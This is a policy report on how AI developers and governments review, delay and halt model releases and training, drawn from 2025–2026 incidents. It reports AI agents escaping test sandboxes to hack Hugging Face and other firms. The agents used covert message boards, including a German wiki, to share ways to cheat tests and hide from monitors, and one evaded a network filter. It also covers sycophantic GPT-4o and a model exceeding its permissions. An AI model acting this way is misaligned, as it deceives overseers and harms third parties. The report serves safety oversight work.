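OpenAI has a board-level safety committee because two attorneys general had leverage over its restructuring. The attorneys general have no comparable agreement with OpenAI's rivals. The White House Accord's commitments also include a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, but no court can enforce the accord.

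A law could require every developer of powerful AI, careful or careless, to have such a committee. Since 2002, American law has similarly required companies listed on the stock market to have an audit committee of independent directors, who hire the outside auditor and oversee its work.

The benefit would depend on what the committee knows. If it sees only the chief executive's summary, it will tend to repeat the chief executive's mistakes, just as judges who rely on the same report tend to make the same mistakes. A law that required a committee but gave it no staff or access to test results could therefore barely reduce the risk.

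A committee of directors is harder to make independent when one owner controls the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire a supervisor and who pays its pension. At a founder-controlled company, the founder can remove the committee's members. Zuckerberg could decline to re-elect a director who blocked a release at Meta, and Musk could do the same at SpaceX. A law could protect committee members from removal during a fixed term, but the owner would still have chosen them.

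OpenAI's experience suggests that such a law should give the committee an explicit power to halt releases, as the memorandum does, and extend that power to training and internal deployment, where the memorandum is vague. The law should also pay for staff and require the company to publish how often the committee intervened. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a critic of OpenAI and a co-author of the Not For Private Gain report, told O'Brien in 2025 that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" or only words on paper, depending on its directors. A law can make the outcome depend less on the directors, but it cannot make them use their power.

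### What governments can do

Outsiders have very different powers over a release:

| Outsider or arrangement | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Stop: it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Covers the European market |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Fine: up to 1 million dollars per violation | Companies write the rules they must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fine: up to 1 million dollars, or 3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
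| California's agreement with OpenAI | Court action to enforce its terms | Applies to OpenAI alone |
| White House Accord | Audit by an outside firm | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Look, test and report | Access depends on the company |
| Regulators under Amodei's proposal | Stop: they could block training, internal deployment or release | Only a proposal |

The European Commission has the strongest power now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If that is not enough, it can take the model off the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

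However, companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission would usually act after people had begun to use it. It could do little about weights that users had already downloaded. Its power also depends on the model reaching the European market, so the Commission is a weak check on training or internal use in California. A company could avoid that power by releasing a model everywhere except Europe, although it would lose the customers there.

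The American state laws can impose financial penalties on a company but cannot block a model's release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking Senate Bill 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it.

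The fines in the state laws are small next to the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, or about 1 million dollars every 16 minutes. At that rate, a European fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be nearly 1 billion dollars. The state laws probably have more effect than their fines suggest, because they force companies to publish their rules and let an attorney general examine their conduct in court, as California began to do with OpenAI in November 2026.

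California could ask a court to enforce its agreement with OpenAI if the company stripped its Safety and Security Committee of its power or ignored the committee's decision. The agreement does not let the attorney general order a hold on a particular model, but it requires senior OpenAI staff to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, when the office can ask how the committee is using its authority.

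### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Embedded evaluators work inside a company but report to an outside organisation. OpenAI presents its November 2026 agreements with four such organisations as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a description Mowshowitz finds plausible.

Some researchers think the access is too narrow to uncover what a company has overlooked. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees,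 that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Even with full access, the evaluators could not stop anything. Amodei has compared Anthropic's planned evaluators with bank supervisors, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out three differences: a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The researchers want AI companies to pay into a common fund for supervisors and to give them, by contract, the power to stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of ability, and agents working outside a sealed test environment.

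A contract could put this in place without waiting for a law, but it would bind only the companies that sign, and a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose that the stops take effect only once enough companies have joined. That would reduce the disadvantage of joining early, but one or two companies could delay the whole scheme by staying out.

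Bank supervision has also failed when the supervisor held strong powers. The Swiss regulator FINMA had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. An AI supervisor would face similar pressure not to halt a model that a company had spent billions on, especially if the evidence of danger was uncertain.

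### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that American law let regulators stop a model before release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, under the proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the model. If they found the risk unacceptable, regulators could block its training, internal deployment or commercial release.

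Amodei's proposal would fill the largest gap in the existing powers, because no other arrangement in the table clearly lets an outsider stop a training run. It would also legally bind every company, which Amodei considers necessary because one careless developer could endanger the public even if the rest were careful. He announced the proposal together with a delay to Anthropic's next training run.

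A regulator, like a company's own reviewers, could approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Its decisions would depend on how the law defined an unacceptable risk and on whether the regulator could hire people able to judge one. A national law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so a long hold could use up much of that lead.

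The proposal is unlikely to become federal law soon. President Trump has dismissed calls for stronger limits and called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News. AI companies also have commercial reasons to shape any law, and a licensing system that large companies can afford might keep smaller ones out.

One part of the plan, a waiting period, would not require a regulator to judge each model. Amodei wants 60 to 90 days to pass before a much more capable new model may help with research on its successors. People could use that time to study the model before it speeds up the work they are trying to check. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, with an exception for safety and security work. The company can lengthen or abandon that period whenever it chooses, and Mathur reports that Amodei himself considers voluntary commitments insufficient.

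## Releases and tests in which review failed

Rules and legal powers help only if people use them in time. In the following cases, someone skipped or rushed through a release gate, or a company passed a model on weak evidence or had no gate where the danger arose.

### Getting round a review

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did this without the board's approval. He said the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model. It later corrected this, saying some results came from an early version of GPT-4 and the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

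According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors learned from an employee in a corridor that the safety board had not approved Microsoft's Bing test, one of several surprises that preceded their dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The safety board had formal authority, but Microsoft already had the model and controlled Bing, so it could start a test without waiting for the safety board's decision.

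On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for such changes. Three months earlier, an xAI executive had said that an employee added another controversial instruction without asking anyone.

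After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced this to a software update that had been live for 16 hours. The update had, through old code, given Grok instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

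xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. Either it passed a review that missed the problem, or the new checks did not cover that part of the software. The round-the-clock monitoring also failed to catch it quickly. xAI apologised and removed the old code, but it did not delay its next model, Grok 4, which it launched the day after the posts.

### A rushed test and a late report

OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a hurry before releasing it in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week for its tests, and that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the team had nine days, and that executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o came out. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

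The Wall Street Journal also reported that an analysis after the launch found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. In August OpenAI published its assessment and rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", the highest rating its framework then allowed for a release. That rating would not have required OpenAI to hold the model, though more time before launch might have let staff fix the problem.

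Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but did not publish the first safety report, a short document called a model card, until about three weeks after the release. At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google had promised to be open about how it assesses such models. Google said that it had tested the model before launch, that the release was "experimental", and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking its promise, which Google denied.

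The failure with Gemini 2.5 Pro was that people were already using the model before outsiders could check Google's tests of it. Google postponed the report by calling the release experimental. Nothing public suggests that the tests themselves were poor.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations of what had gone wrong.

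OpenAI's update had gone through the usual review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test that measured flattery. It released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

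The favourable figures were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Asking whether users like a model's answers is a poor check on a model that has learned to please them, since the training and the test reward the same flaw. The testers' doubts came from a different kind of evidence, so they deserved more weight.

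OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely and users appear satisfied. It also planned tests for flattery and an optional trial phase in which some users could comment on a model before launch. The new rule on behaviour makes a tester's objection harder to dismiss, but OpenAI staff still decide which objections are serious enough to block a launch.

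### How OpenAI missed the signs before the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known failure happened while OpenAI was testing models internally. In the spring and summer of 2026, it trained and tested AI agents that it meant, in most cases, to isolate from each other and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared software package service into a message board and then used it to get online. In July, some of them broke into Hugging Face.

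Staff noticed parts of this several times, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
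| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert about the shared service | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in |

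According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN panel found that engineers understood the May traffic only after an audit in July. But OpenAI's timeline shows that by 27 June its responders knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were using a message board and moving through the network. The responders knew enough to stop the test but decided that they did not need to.

Eight days later, the leaders handling the July response did not know the message board existed, although at least two groups at OpenAI had seen it. Their repairs erased it by accident, and agents built another the day after the tests resumed. If the leaders had known what those groups knew, they would have had a strong reason to keep the tests paused until they understood why the agents were communicating.

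OpenAI also did not run automated monitors on these tests, although it already used them to read the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It had switched off some of the protections that customers' models have, to measure the agents' full hacking ability. That is a legitimate way to test, but it left OpenAI relying heavily on the isolation of the test environment.

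OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It improved those monitors using lessons from the break-in, so the estimate probably overstates what the earlier version would have caught. An alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which staff did not do on 27 June.

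Flaws in the test contributed to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in were among those 198. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to get a passing score, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded that kind of cheating. Reviewing the test for broken tasks would have removed part of the agents' reason to break out.

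### A research finding or a security incident

OpenAI had rules for security incidents but did not always treat an agent's misbehaviour as one. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", to be reported in publications such as system cards. Under that practice, a researcher may record an agent's unauthorised messages as an interesting result, whereas a security team would consider a shutdown.

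In a second incident, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as another message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. An outside group called Nightingale counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. According to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident in September only after Reuters had reported it.

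Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It argued that the wiki incident resembled misalignment it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The comparison is reasonable for the agents' behaviour, but the wiki belonged to someone else, whose moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June while the agents posted ways to get around them.

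Nightingale found that the editing stopped soon after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If that is right, OpenAI could stop this activity without a formal incident process, but it could not rely on such an informal response to warn the teams running other tests.

The European Commission said OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when. European law requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these.

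### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

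METR's findings provide strong evidence about the agents but little about OpenAI's organisation. Its three investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not study the missed signs in May. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

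The investigators initially planned two visits to OpenAI but made three, spending six days there in total. David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and editing but not its substantive conclusions. It also considered OpenAI forthcoming and thought the exercise set a good precedent.

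In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with models' abilities. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once.

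The panel thought the problem went beyond speed, because training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. More time for review would not be enough if the reviewers' tests could not reveal such goals. The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on METR's investigation, so its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is not independent evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. According to the brief's summary, the panel gave no probability of a severe loss of control and made no recommendations.

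OpenAI concluded that it should have acted on some of the early signs and that weaknesses in how it passed them on contributed to the break-in. This admission matters more than the company's general promises to improve, because it identifies an organisational failure that better isolation alone would not fix.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it was responding by centralising how it handles incidents. In its technical report, the company commits to defining which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test or approve restarting it. It also promises tools that can find and stop a particular test running anywhere in the company.

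The most useful change requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule. But the rule applies only to alerts that the system classes as most severe, and the June alert might have fallen into a lower category.

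OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every training run and test that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. It also paused some training and kept one of the models, which had driven most of the attack, in restricted storage.

In September the company set up a process for reporting misalignment publicly, which it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case and ask for its disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The process should make it harder for a case to stay within one research team, but it does not give the employee who flags it the authority to stop a test.

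In its review, OpenAI was still finding cases more than two months after the break-in. On 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no access to private data. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, found details of this activity on the open web and brought them to OpenAI. Transluce also found a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. The company's slow discovery is harder to excuse because outsiders could detect some of the activity without access to its systems.

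### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three other developers disclosed similar incidents after OpenAI did, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic said that it had searched about 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It later found a fourth case. On 5 August Meta said that one of its Muse models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave the model access to the internet. On 18 September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google acknowledged that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

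The security firm Irregular, an outside contractor, was running the test in which Meta's model escaped. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's models also got out of a third party's test environment, but they do not name the third party. Several developers that use the same contractor can benefit from its expertise but can also be affected by the same mistake, so a developer that hires out a test still has to check for itself that the test environment is closed.

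OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old records, where it found failures it had missed. Having several developers brings this benefit only if they tell each other what went wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

### Sorting the causes

The cases had different causes, and some had more than one. The table gives a judgement on each from the public evidence:

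| Case | Competition or deadlines | Scattered information | Weak tests | Unclear or unenforced authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Unknown | Contributed | Unknown | Main cause |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Main cause | No sign | Contributed | No sign |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report, 2025 | Possible | No sign | No sign | Contributed |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No clear sign | No sign | Main cause | No sign |
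| Grok, May 2025 | No clear sign | No sign | No sign | Main cause |
| Grok, July 2025 | Possible | Unknown | Probable | Unknown |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Contributed | Main cause | Contributed | Main cause |

Decentralised work inside a company clearly contributed to two of these failures. At xAI, one person could change a public product without anyone else's approval. At OpenAI, separate groups saw pieces of the same problem in May and June, and nobody was responsible for combining them. A rule that sends certain changes or warnings to a shared reviewer would have addressed both failures.

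Central control would have helped little in the two GPT-4o cases. Collecting information at the top is of limited use if the people there have already decided not to wait. In 2024 executives set the launch date, and the safety team worked to meet it. In 2025 the people who approved the update had heard the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. Before the Hugging Face break-in, according to The New York Times, executives turned down two employees' request for closer monitoring because they wanted the models released on time.

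Evidence of competition between companies is clearest in the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, which came the day before Google's conference, and weaker in the other cases. A company under no pressure from rivals could still have a poorly configured test or an employee who ignores the rules, though it might have more time to find them.

The 2026 break-ins all happened during testing, so a review before public release would have come too late to prevent them. A developer needs a separate review before it starts a dangerous test, to check that the environment is closed, that the tasks are possible, and who will stop the test if something looks wrong.

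### Why these cases give no failure rate

This section includes only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often review fails. Working that out would also require counting the reviews that worked, including those in which staff found and fixed a problem before anyone outside the company heard of it. Companies rarely publish such cases.

Ranking developers by their number of known review failures can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one company reviews 200 models and updates and has four known failures, while another reviews 20 and has two. The first has twice as many failures, but its failure rate is 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the second. If the second company notices only half of its failures, its true rate is 20 percent.

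The known cases are not a random sample of failures. Reporters prompted the disclosures about the German wiki and Gemini, and Anthropic found its cases by looking for them. OpenAI warned that its six September reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation.

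Anthropic's search comes closest to showing how often review fails. It found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. But this is a rate of break-ins per run, and a review can fail without leading to a break-in. Many of the runs may also have had no route to the internet. If only 30 had one, Claude broke into somebody's systems in one in ten of the runs where it could have.

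## Releases and training runs that were held back

Companies rarely announce that a review worked, but in 2026 several disclosed that they had delayed, restricted or cancelled a model or training run. These decisions show which dangers a company will delay work over, and at what stage it stops. Most of the accounts come from the companies themselves, and they choose which delays to mention.

The last row of the table concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

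| Held back | Who decided | Stated reason | Length | What ended it | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos: general release | Anthropic | Skill at hacking | February to June | Stronger safeguards | Meta launched Muse Spark |
| Claude Fable 5: release, after launch | US administration | A way round its safeguards | At least a week in June | Unclear | No known withdrawals |
| OpenAI's latest models: reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Better-protected research environments | Anthropic did not pause its most capable models |
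| Anthropic's riskier training environments and some hacking tests | Anthropic | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks in summer | Unclear | OpenAI also paused some training |
| GPT-6 Astra: release | OpenAI | "Critical" hacking ability | 27 days from warning to first customers; some limits remain | Safeguards on the public version | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| A Muse model: release | Meta | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI released Astra |
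| OpenAI's most capable models: training, testing and tool use | OpenAI | An agent got round a network filter | From September; about two months at most for some work | No announced end | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: release | OpenAI | Exceeded its permissions in tests | Apparently permanent | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 instead | Google released Gemini Neon |
| New Anthropic models: general release and full internal use | Anthropic | Weak filters; more testing needed | No fixed length | For release, better filters | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 |
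| Anthropic's next model: pretraining | Anthropic | Security and alignment | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic decides in January | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 |

### Mythos, Fable 5 and Astra

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to a small group of partners who work on defence against hacking. Other customers could use models of this class from June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei later listed this delay among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

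Amodei wrote this in October in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin of Encode, so it is a defence of his own record. Anthropic also held Mythos back when it believed it was months ahead. Since February, its policy has allowed it to continue if it lacks a significant lead, so that decision doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a rival close behind.

The hold gave defenders some time. In October, about eight months after February, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. For half of those eight months, only the partners were allowed to use a Mythos-class model. However, Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

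Claude Fable 5 is the only model in the table that somebody outside the company kept off the market. Anthropic launched it in June, and it was soon offline. The Trump administration said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *AI #173*, from the weekly series by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argued on the seventh day of the suspension that Anthropic could not do this, because a model that writes secure code well has to understand how attackers break code, so no filter can cleanly separate defensive requests from offensive ones. On this view, Anthropic could either let such requests through or remove much of Fable's ability to program.

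Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the suspension did not last, but it is unclear how the company satisfied the administration. The American government was able to keep a model offline months before Amodei proposed a law for that purpose. The episode also shows a difficulty with such a power, because if Mowshowitz was right about jailbreaks, the administration had set a condition that no capable programming model could meet, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

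OpenAI gave the first customers access to Astra 27 days after its August warning about the model's hacking ability. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests, and only vetted users get a model without that restriction. Restricting one ability costs a company much less than withholding the whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it relies on the kind of filters that failed to satisfy the administration in Fable's case.

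### Pauses after models got out

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused a narrower set of work after finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company suspended some of its pre-release hacking tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The pause lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

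Anthropic also disclosed that its models had been inside other people's computers for 10 to 34 hours at a time, which suggests why a pause was necessary. If a monitor could have stopped such a test within minutes, a later pause would have mattered less because there would have been less damage to prevent.

In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. One of Meta's Muse models had hacked another company the month before, but it is unclear whether that caused the delay. Zuckerberg used the delay to suggest that companies can manage without a common rule, although Amodei cites Anthropic's own holds as a reason to have one.

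OpenAI stopped work again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

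In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after learning that its agents were moving through the network. Three months later, the company halted a run over one agent's conversation with a chatbot, and within days it began a much wider pause. This is good evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to stop, although it took a break-in and a public investigation to bring about the change.

### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

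OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release in late September, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, the company had released two successors, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November. It is unclear whether Astra 6.2 is a repaired version of the shelved model or came from a separate run. Customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a new Astra.

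OpenAI also does not appear to have announced an end to its September pause. But it would have had to test Astra 6.2 with tools before selling it, so at least some of the paused work must have restarted by then. On 16 November it signed an agreement for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run. The pause therefore seems to have ended in stages or allowed exceptions. OpenAI had promised to wait until it was confident in its safeguards, and if it had announced what they were, outsiders could have judged whether it kept that promise.

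### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei explained his reasons for slowing down in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Pacing in this sense does not require companies to halt training or technical progress.

He gave two reasons for writing in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked every leading developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

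Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time could not act as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong in training, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model leaves open whether anyone learns enough during a delay to justify it. Amodei thinks they would, but he offers this as a judgement rather than a measurement, and six weeks is only 6 to 12 percent of the year or two he says would help.

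### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun to slow down on its own. The company had gone public eleven days earlier.

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* described a delay to training. Amodei's essay confirms that the delay applies to training, for a model that does not exist yet. In the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least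 six weeks" and moved it from November to January.

Anthropic also held back releases, separately from its training delay. Amodei writes that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse, were not good enough for more capable models. He does not give the length of the pause. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and limited its use while staff continued testing and improved their monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the release pause from the training delay and adds that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

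Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei says that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred led to the delay.

### How Anthropic is using the time

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. This may slow the development of Anthropic's models more than the delay does, because those people will not be working on new abilities when training restarts.

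The company has also set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. It is replacing some outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. It also now assesses the safety of major changes to model design before using them in training.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which he says is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. If the number is typical, other developers that have not paused to look probably have thousands of similar flaws, and some of these developers may be training models on the affected systems now.

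Most of this work protects the weights from thieves. That is worth doing because a stolen model has no safeguards, but it would not have stopped the summer's break-ins, in which models got out of test environments by themselves. The changes to monitoring, training data and reinforcement learning environments address that problem more directly. Amodei does not say what results in either area would satisfy him in January.

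### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the period over time. He thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately helping to build its successor.

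The 14-day wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. If a company trains a new frontier model every ten weeks, a 14-day wait lets its researchers use the newest model for eight of those weeks. A 60-day wait leaves them ten days, and with a 90-day wait the next model arrives before they may use the current one.

Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, but much of it is hard to tell apart from other research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and that nobody has promised to check that the 14 days are observed or to publish a log of what staff used the new model for. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge which work qualifies, which would answer part of the objection if Anthropic arranged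 it.

### Whether six weeks is long

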